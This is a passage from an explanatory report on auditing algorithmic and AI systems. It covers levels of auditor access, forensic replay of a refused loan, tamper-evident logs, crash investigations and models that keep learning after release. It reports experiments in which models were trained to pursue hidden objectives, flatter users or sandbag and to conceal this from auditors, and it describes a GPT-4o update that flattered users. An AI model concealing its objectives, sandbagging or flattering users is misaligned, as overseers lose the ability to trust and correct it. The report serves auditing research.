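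The slowest LIME proofs by Yadav and colleagues took 1.5 minutes each. At that rate, one computer would need almost three years to produce proofs for a million decisions. A bank could afford this, but each proof would probably take much longer for a network the size of Nubank's. Proving how the lender trained the network is harder still. According to an undated article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the type of proof that is short and quick to check takes a prohibitive amount of computation to produce. Another type takes much less, but the proofs grow with the size of the computation being proved.

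### How much access is enough?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit. It works for any kind of model, and it gives the auditor evidence about the particular system in question. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that a rigorous audit needs more. They distinguish several levels of access, which for the lender would look like this:

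| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Decisions on the applications she submits | Compare approval rates and matched pairs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as exact probabilities or some activations | See how close each decision was |
| White-box | All parameters and activations, and permission to retrain the network | Search for failures more efficiently, use probes and steering |
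| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the lender's own test results | Check the data, the target and the lender's precautions |

They argue that rare failures are hard to find through queries alone, because the auditor has to guess which inputs might cause trouble. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate where to look. For example, someone who knew the weights of the earlier linear classifier could choose changes to an input that move its score much further than random changes of the same size. They also argue that queries do not separate a system's parts. If the lender runs a hand-written filter before the network, the auditor sees a refusal but cannot tell which of the two produced it. Queries also give little help with repairs.

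While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated. It has some merit as far as source code is concerned, for the reason Kroll and colleagues give, but it does not justify withholding the parameters, the training data or the records of internal tests. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could not have traced the hospital algorithm's bias without knowing that it predicted costs.

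Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the company's own servers, or work in secure rooms on its premises, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access beyond queries is still "highly limited" and that outside access depends on the developers' discretion. An auditor without a legal power to demand more can use only the access the developer grants.

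### Searching for a hidden objective

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of doing what people wanted. Reward models are software that rates a model's answers during training. The researchers taught Claude 52 invented biases of this software, for example that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, and trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

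This result supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so it does not show which kind of access mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes their success largely to the data. Four teams and one model are also too few to show how often each kind of access works.

In a May 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had an automated auditor investigate the same kind of model without access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden motivation in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the tool that translates activations into text, and in less than 3 per cent without that tool, even when it had other interpretability tools.

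Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found less favourable results for white-box access. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the internals.

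White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confessing. For those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One white-box tool lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the investigator, which sometimes underused a tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same access.

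The results also depend on how researchers build the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits succeeded much more often on models that tended to state their planted bias, with a correlation of 0.79. A company's real model may be easier or harder to audit than any of these. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which auditors with black-box and internal tools misjudged most of the models, although internal probes did better than black-box methods.

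*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) recommends matching the kind of access to the audit question. Comparing approval rates requires the decisions and the applicants' characteristics, while testing whether a model's safeguards survive retraining requires its parameters.

Outside checks and interpretability also make each other more useful. If a probe suggests that the lender's network represents something like "recent immigrant", the auditor knows which groups to compare and can check whether their approvals differ. If she finds a gap in approvals first, she knows which concept to look for inside the network. *How to train your model organism* recommends evaluating internal readings together with the model's ordinary answers, since an auditor who can see activations can almost certainly query the model too.

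### If the lender answers the auditor differently

Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the lender gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta cleaned up the results Japanese regulators saw in its advertising library instead of systematically removing scam advertisements.

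A few false answers can be enough. Suppose the auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the gap in approval rates, d, is one percentage point above the permitted gap, ε. Each false answer changes one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two of them hide the excess. In general the lender needs at least

m = (d − ε) × n_min

false answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample.

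To catch this, the auditor can include canaries, which are cases whose real answer she already knows, perhaps because somebody submitted them as an ordinary customer. With k canaries among n cases, the chance that at least one exposes the lender is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a canary looks like any other case. With two false answers in 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, the resulting chance is only 2 per cent.

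Godinot and colleagues therefore propose an oblivious audit, in which the lender does not know which answers the auditor will use. The lender and the auditor first agree on a large pool of applications. The lender decides all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then picks a random sample and looks up only those answers, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from the owner of a database which entries someone reads. To pass reliably, the lender has to shrink the gap across the whole pool. If the pool's smaller group has N_min members, the lender passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

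m = (d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample.

Godinot and colleagues calculated what this would mean for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries:

| Data, and groups compared | False answers, ordinary / oblivious | Chance of detection, ordinary / oblivious |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card defaults, by gender | 38 / 152 | 20% / 36% |
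| Criminal reoffending, by race | 39 / 156 | 68% / 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

The safety margin in these examples is so large that the provider has to remove the whole gap instead of half of it, and from a pool twice the size of the sample. The number of false answers therefore roughly quadruples, and their share of all answers doubles. But the formula gives a number that is enough for the provider, not the smallest number that would work, so the real improvement may be smaller than the table shows.

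The lookups themselves are fast, each taking between about a thousandth of a second and 3.6 seconds, depending on the size of the database. The audit is weak where one group is small, as with the hate-speech data, and it can mislead if the pool does not resemble the lender's real applicants.

A lender could also answer every question honestly and change its network afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the gap could then grow if the new network only has to repeat the B decisions that the auditor saw. Let N be the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the lender reversed them, meaning refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other. The auditor can pin down at most B of these, so whichever cases she picks, the gap can grow by at least

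(N − B) / s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose 10,000 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 50 per cent of one and 45 per cent of the other. Then N is 5,000 + 4,500 = 9,500. If the auditor checks 3,120 decisions, enough to detect the 5-point gap, the gap can still grow by (9,500 − 3,120) / 10,000, or about 64 points. Even this assumes that she spends every check on a decision the lender might want to reverse. If she takes half her cases from each group and wants the sample to reflect the true gap to within 2 points, the gap can grow by about 78 points.

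These figures are for a company that can give any applicant any decision, which no lender could do without ruining its business. When Verma, Manisha and Gujar restricted the company to ordinary models, the gap grew far less. With a simple linear model on the criminal reoffending data, checking more than about 50 people left very little room for manipulation.

They leave repeated audits and continuous monitoring to future research. A cryptographic commitment would address the problem more directly, if the lender had the computing power to generate the proofs. The lender would have to commit to its network before the audit and prove that every later decision came from that network. The refused applicant could then check that the audit results apply to the network that scored her.

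## How does a forensic audit reconstruct what happened?

An auditor can use approval rates and matched pairs to learn how the lender's system treats applicants in general. To find out why the lender refused one woman in May, the auditor needs a forensic audit, which reconstructs a single decision from preserved models, data and records, away from the live system.

### From the refusal to its cause

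Suppose the lender's letter gives frequent changes of address as a main reason, but the applicant moved only once in the past year. She complains, and a regulator sends an auditor.

The auditor first has the lender preserve everything that shaped the decision, including the exact version of the network, the input it received, the 36 per cent cut-off and other settings, and the surrounding software, such as the program that imports files from the credit bureau. She also asks for the bureau's original file and a record of what the loan officer saw on screen. She copies all of it, notes who has handled the copy, and tests only the copy.

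Next she replays the decision by feeding the stored input to the stored system. The result should be 40 per cent, the score from May. If it is 37, something is missing from the copy, and further tests on it would be unreliable evidence about the May decision.

Once the replay matches, she changes one thing at a time (the numbers are invented):

| What the auditor changes | Estimated risk | Decision |
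|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | Refused |
| Income, to this year's figure | 39% | Refused |
| One missed payment removed | 37% | Refused |
| One of two recorded moves removed | 34% | Approved |

The second move made the difference, but the replay can't show whether it happened. The auditor has to check the bureau's original file, which lists one move. In April the lender had updated the program that imports the bureau's data into the network, and the new version counted the day the applicant left her old flat and the day she entered the new one as separate moves. When the auditor runs the bureau's file through the March version, the network receives one move and the score is 34, so the fault was in the import program.

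She then looks for similar cases by rerunning every application since April from people who had moved once. If 140 other refusals turn into approvals, the regulator can order the lender to reassess those people too, even though none of them complained. She also asks who approved the April update, whether anybody tested it, and whether the loan officer could have noticed that the application form listed only one move.

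Her report should also list what she couldn't establish. She doesn't know whether the officer would have approved the loan at 34 per cent, or whether the applicant would have repaid it. She also doesn't know why the network gives so much weight to moving house, but she didn't need to know that to find the error.

Interpretability could still have saved her time. For a model with 291 features, like Nubank's, testing each feature takes 291 runs, but testing every pair takes 42,195. With a tool that identified the likely features, she could have tested those first.

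### Why the copy is frozen, and why a replay can fail

A live system is poor evidence because it changes. The provider may update it, and a system that learns during use may no longer behave as it did in May. Test applications could also end up among the lender's real records. Schneider and Breitinger (2020) add in *Towards AI Forensics* that someone who has misused an AI system could reset it to an earlier state to hide the evidence. With a frozen copy, the lender's own expert can repeat every test and dispute the results.

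Even a good copy may not give the same output twice. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time, and another model of chip may split them differently. For a credit score, the effect is usually tiny and matters only close to the cut-off, so the auditor can decide in advance how large a difference she will accept.

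Language models are harder to replay because they usually generate each word partly at random, and one different word can change everything after it. If the lender stored the random numbers, the auditor can reuse them. Otherwise, she can run the same case many times. If the model refuses the applicant in 93 of 100 runs, she can report that a refusal was likely (93 per cent, give or take about 5 points), but not that she has reproduced the decision.

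Outside services are the hardest part of a decision to reconstruct. The bureau's file changes from week to week, but the lender can store the version it received. A provider that offers its model only over the internet may withdraw the old version, and the lender will have no copy of it.

If nobody kept the original model, retraining is unlikely to reproduce it exactly. Schneider and Breitinger attribute this to random starting values, the random order of the training data and variations in hardware. Investigators can build an approximate model instead. The system's recorded inputs and outputs are more useful for this than its training data, because they show what the system actually did. However, as with a LIME explanation, what is true of the approximation may not be true of the original.

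### Records that reveal tampering

The audit also depends on records that the lender controls. A hash chain is a common way to expose later changes to them. Each log entry includes a hash calculated from its own content and the previous entry's hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a hash chain with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

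A toy version shows how it works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 1. Suppose the lender later wants to hide the import error and changes the number of moves from 2 to 1:

| Entry | Content | Hash stored in May | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import program, version 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | Moves: 2, changed to 1 | 35 | 34 |
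| 3 | Score: 40 | 85 | 78 |

For the original second entry, 7 × 19 + 2 = 135, so its hash is the last two digits, 35. After the change the sum is 134, so the stored hash no longer matches. If the lender replaces 35 with 34, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from 35. With two digits, a forger would get a matching hash by luck once in a hundred tries, but with SHA-256 this is practically impossible.

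The lender could still recalculate every hash from the altered entry onward, and the new chain would be consistent. It could also delete the last entries without breaking the rest of the chain. The auditor can detect either change only if someone outside the lender holds the latest genuine hash, here 85. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service or having a neutral party keep the log.

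A chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose a signed packet of evidence for every credit decision, but they assume that the lender issues the packets honestly. Their prototype can produce about 4,120 packets a second, or a million in about four minutes, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

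Each packet refers to a diagram, published in advance, that shows how factors such as gender may influence a decision and which of those routes are forbidden. In a test with invented applicants, Kareem and Çeliktaş deliberately included direct discrimination by gender. Using the correct diagram, they found that gender changed 43 per cent of decisions through a forbidden route. When they left that route out of the diagram, the figure dropped to 1.2 per cent. A lender could therefore miss the discrimination even if its log were intact.

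### The Uber test car, second by second

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. It looks for causes and does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the system's log:

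| Seconds before impact | Classified the woman as | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Moving along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it |
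| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman in good time but never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it had to predict her path without them. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that rate could not prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard, even to reduce the impact.

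The logged speeds indicate that the car was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 43 mph, this is about 27 metres at Uber's braking limit and about 21 metres at the braking that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. The formula leaves out the time the brakes take to engage, so the car might not have stopped in time even with the harder braking, but it would have been going much more slowly.

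Investigators also used evidence from outside the driving system. The operator told them she had been attending to the system's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, a camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

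The NTSB could explain the crash without finding out why the network's classification kept switching between vehicle and bicycle. But it needed the system's intermediate outputs and design rules, which a log of inputs and final actions would not have contained.

Uber supplied most of this evidence. Investigators checked its data on the car's movements against Volvo's own recorders and found the two consistent. Those recorders did not capture how the system had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline comes from Uber's data alone.

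Uber and Volvo each tested what might have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Both results are plausible, but each company was testing its own product. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Uber had changed its software after studying this crash, so its result is little evidence of how the new version would handle a different one.

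By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the one-second delay and made the system remember an object's earlier positions.

### Benavides v. Tesla and the missing file

Uber cooperated with a public agency in its case, but the family of Naibel Benavides Leon had to fight for the crash data. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, killed her and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, beside a road in Florida after the driver looked away to pick up his phone.

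Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcript that within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its video and sensor data into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. For years Tesla said it did not have the file. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs recovered it. In 2024 their lawyers collected the car's Autopilot computer from the Florida police. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected strongly, because starting the computer could have triggered a software update and put the deleted file at risk. He worked on a forensic copy instead, and within minutes found the deleted data and proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla later acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

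The safety expert Koopman likewise says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that nobody should touch the car's computer after a serious crash, and that its memory card needs a documented chain of custody.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through Angulo's parked truck. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) gives the car's speed as 62 mph, at which it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it proved the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Both could be right, and the jury had to decide how to divide responsibility.

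On 1 August 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025), the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the file on purpose, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation.

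The jury reached this verdict without needing an explanation of Autopilot's networks. The plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected, what path it had planned and whether it had warned the driver. They also needed access to the car's computer, which may be harder to get next time. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

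Tesla has also settled other cases before trial. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 the company settled a case over a fatal 2023 crash into a fire engine in California, on confidential terms. Such a settlement can compensate a family, but other drivers may never learn what the car's data showed.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike in either crash case, outsiders investigating Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had a copy of the system they could run themselves. The Dutch city had used the model to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and officials used the ranking to choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the trained model and its training data. They published their findings in 2023, after the city had stopped using the model.

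The reporters built profiles of imaginary recipients, changed their characteristics and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The model combined hundreds of decision trees. Anyone can read a single tree, but it is hard to follow how hundreds of them add up to one score. The reporters didn't need to, because they had the model and could show the effect of each characteristic by running it.

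The city also could not falsify the answers, because the reporters ran the model themselves. Their experiment reconstructed how the model ranked people, but it did not show what happened to any one person. To show that the city had wrongly investigated a particular woman, they would have needed her stored input, her score at the time, and a record of what officials did with that score.

### When several components share the cause

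Changing one thing at a time fails when two faults could each have produced the same result. Suppose the import program counted the applicant's move twice, and another company's fraud filter mistakenly flagged her phone number. The lender refuses anyone with a score above 36 per cent or a fraud flag.

| Import program | Fraud filter | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | On | 40% | Refused |
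| Corrected | On | 34% | Refused |
| Faulty | Off | 40% | Refused |
| Corrected | Off | 34% | Approved |

Correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so each company could truthfully say that the lender would have refused her anyway.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, use a definition of responsibility that handles this. A component is responsible if it becomes decisive after some other changes that by themselves leave the outcome as it was. With k as the smallest number of such changes, the usual measure of its responsibility is

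1 / (1 + k)

The applicant is still refused after the fraud filter is switched off, but she gets the loan once the import program is also corrected. So k is 1, and the import program's responsibility is one half. By the same reasoning, the filter's responsibility is also one half. A fault that was decisive on its own would have a responsibility of 1.

The method was tested on systems that recommend films and products, in which nine search routes each suggest items and later stages choose what to display. In one example, *Mary Poppins* did not appear in a user's top ten. One of the routes responsible for its absence had never suggested the film but had boosted competing films that took its place. Across 258,809 such cases from three datasets, switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible components.

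The auditor also has to rerun every stage after the one she changes. If she corrected the import program but kept the stored score of 40, she would wrongly conclude that the correction made no difference.

An exhaustive search takes much more computation as the number of components grows. Nine components that can each be on or off have 512 combinations, while thirty have over a billion, and Li and colleagues do not claim that their search would work at that scale. The method measures causal influence, so a responsibility of one half does not mean that a company owes half the damages. A court would still have to ask whether either company had been careless.

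### What operators have to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. For credit scoring, the duties start in December 2027.

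The six-month minimum is short for a forensic audit. An organisation that kept logs only that long could delete the record of a May refusal by the end of November. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case recovered their data five and a half years after the crash. These articles also do not require anyone to keep a working copy of an old model. A lender could probably comply by logging only the time, score and version number, and still be unable to replay the decision.

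The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose for language models would record much more, from the choice of model and training data to testing, release and later changes. It would also record human decisions, including who approved a release, for what purpose, and which safeguards they waived. Their example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With such a trail, the bank could look up which version was running that day, which instructions and settings it used, and who had approved its release. In the refused loan case, the trail would show who approved the April update.

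They have published working software, but only as a demonstration. They leave it to future research to find out whether auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change how organisations behave. Protecting customers' privacy can also limit an audit. The software can store a hash of a conversation instead of the text, which lets an auditor check a transcript if somebody still has one, but she cannot replay the conversation without the text.

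### What record-keeping does to the people recorded

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that organisations change their work to make it recordable, and that this has side effects. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Half said that record-keeping had improved their organisation, for instance by improving compliance, but 23 per cent said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would preserve the record of both changes, but only if the system logged them.

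Records kept for accountability can also be used for surveillance. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47 per cent of respondents said that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 41 per cent said that it recorded information about users. One respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling" among employees. Only 18 per cent were concerned that someone might reuse the data for another purpose. The researchers recruited respondents online and relied on self-reports, so the percentages may not hold for organisations in general.

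The Uber case shows how hard it is to decide how much to monitor workers. The camera that filmed the operator provided some of the most important evidence about the crash, but it also filmed her throughout every shift. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings beforehand. More frequent reviews might have revealed her phone use and prevented the crash, which is an argument for more surveillance of operators, at least in dangerous work. There is much less reason to monitor a loan officer's every click. A lender could use its logs only for complaints and audits, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest also logging who reads them.

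Even a complete log leaves out the reasons behind the rules. Uber's log shows that the system suppressed braking for one second, but not why it was designed that way. The NTSB learned from the company that engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The lender's log can prove that the cut-off was 36 per cent on the day of the refusal. But the auditor has to ask the manager who set the cut-off why it was not 41 per cent, which would have got the applicant her loan despite the import error.

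## What changes when the system keeps learning after release?

The auditor could replay the May refusal because the lender had kept the version of the network that made it. Replaying a decision is much harder if the network's parameters change every day, or after every customer. Test results also go out of date sooner, because each update produces a network that nobody has tested.

### Online learning, retraining and memory

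In online learning, training continues while the system is in use. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, describe a model that learns from a stream of data and takes each new data point into account, instead of learning from separate batches. A common form of the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters after t updates, and L measures the model's error on the newest case. The gradient ∇L gives how fast that error would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and the step size η (eta) sets how far. Ordinary training takes the same kind of step but ends before release, whereas a model that learns online decides real cases between steps.

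Many companies retrain their systems periodically instead of letting them learn continuously. They collect new data, train a new version, test it and release it. Its parameters stay fixed until the next release, so a lender can say that version 12 made every decision in April.

A system with a growing memory can also change while its parameters stay the same. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the parameters of the most advanced models at release. Claude seems to remember its users because it stores information from their chats in a separate database and looks it up later. If a loan officer used an assistant like this, an auditor would need both the model and the notes the assistant had read on the day of the decision.

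### A refusal that today's model would not make

Suppose a lender uses a model with a single weight θ to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. The applicant's payment record x runs from 0 to 1, her score is θx, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.50.

On Monday θ is 0.60. An applicant with a record of 0.8 scores 0.48, so the lender refuses her. On Tuesday another customer, who has a perfect record (x = 1), pays off her loan. The model had given her a score of 0.60, and the right answer turned out to be y = 1. If the error is L = ½(θx − y)², then

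∇L = (θx − y)x = (0.60 − 1) × 1 = −0.40

With a step size of 0.125, the new weight is 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.65. Real step sizes are much smaller, so it would take many customers to move the weight this far.

| | Monday's model | Tuesday's model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| The applicant's score | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved |
| Record needed for approval | 0.83 | 0.77 |

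If she asks for the reasons on Wednesday, the lender has the same problem as after an update by its provider, but now it can arise overnight. If the lender ran its explanation method on the current model, it would be explaining an approval, and a counterfactual would show her that a record of 0.77 is enough, when hers was 0.80.

A lending system that keeps learning after release can change its decision on an applicant between Monday and Tuesday because another customer repaid a loan, even if nothing about the applicant changed. A full explanation of the decision would have to include other customers' data and the order in which the system received it.

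### A test result that expires

Suppose an auditor tests the lender's network and finds that approval rates for two groups are 2 percentage points apart. The limit is 5 points, so the network passes. Each daily update then widens the gap by 0.1 points. After 30 days the gap reaches the limit, and the next update pushes the gap past it.

The auditor could hardly have noticed any single step. With approval rates near 50 per cent, she would need about 3.9 million cases per group to detect a change of 0.1 points, by the earlier sample-size formula, even if she knew the previous gap exactly. She would need only about 4,400 per group to detect the whole 3-point rise. A rule that accepts any update within half a point of the previous day's version would have accepted every update, so she has to compare each new version with the one she originally tested.

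She can do much better if the lender saves its versions, because she can run the same applications through two of them and remove the effect of differences between applicants. Suppose an update turns 0.1 per cent of group B's applications from approvals into refusals and changes nothing else. She would expect to find eight changed decisions among 8,000 applications. Even six, all in the same direction, would be unlikely if each change were equally likely to help or harm the applicant. So she can detect with 8,000 saved applications what would otherwise take millions of fresh ones, although she would need more if the update also changed some decisions in the group's favour.

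### Drift and feedback loops

A lender might let its network keep learning because the world keeps changing after release. This drift can affect the inputs, as when more cross-border workers apply for loans. It can also affect what the inputs predict. For example, frequent changes of address may predict missed payments until more people start moving for work.

A change in the inputs is easier to detect because nobody has to wait for outcomes. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) compared batches of patients from two hospitals. With 25 patients per batch, their drift score told the hospitals apart with an accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 or more, it separated them perfectly, but at the threshold they had set in advance, it caught every shift only with batches of 500 or more. It raised no false alarms. The method does not detect changes in what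 the inputs mean, which they leave to later work.

For a lender, those changes also take longer to show. Nubank's model predicts whether a customer will be behind on payments six months ahead, so a network that learned from those outcomes today would be learning from loans made half a year ago. It could not react as immediately as the formula for online learning suggests.

The lender also has to decide how quickly the model should forget. Berghoff, Biggio and their co-authors call this a dilemma between plasticity (taking in new information) and stability (keeping old knowledge that still holds). The simplest case is a model that estimates one repayment rate θ by moving it a little toward each new outcome y:

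θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(y − θ(t))

After n customers, a share of (1 − η)ⁿ of the starting estimate remains. That share falls to 5 per cent after about 300 customers if η is 0.01, and after about 3,000 if η is 0.001. A model with the larger η adapts sooner, but a short run of bad luck can also distort its estimate more. Simple models can balance speed and stability well, according to Berghoff, Biggio and their co-authors, but mathematical guarantees require very strong assumptions.

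The model's decisions also determine what data it gets next, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose 80 per cent of recent immigrants would repay, and the lender serves any group whose observed repayment rate is at least 70 per cent. If it starts with ten loans to recent immigrants, there is a 12 per cent chance that six or fewer borrowers repay. The lender then stops lending to the group, so it never gets the data that would correct its mistake. A lender that overestimates a group tends to correct its mistake, because it keeps lending and sees the defaults.

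A faithful and true explanation of a later refusal would be that recent immigrants had a poor repayment record with this lender. To find out whether that record is representative, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. This would cost money, and some of those people would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

Poisoning also becomes easier, because a system that learns from everyone who uses it gives all of them some influence over its future behaviour.

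### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes it as using people's replies to refine its conversational model. Users soon got it to post abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that the company's head of research apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Tay is the usual example of online learning going wrong, but public accounts do not establish whether the replies changed its parameters or whether it mostly stored and repeated phrases.

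In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's own tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

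The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This update, about the fifth major one in a year, was periodic retraining, so a single thumbs-up did not change the model that received it. But users' reactions to earlier versions helped shape the next one, which created a feedback loop. Testing before release does not remove that risk if nobody tests for the behaviour that users reward.

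### Learning from users in 2026

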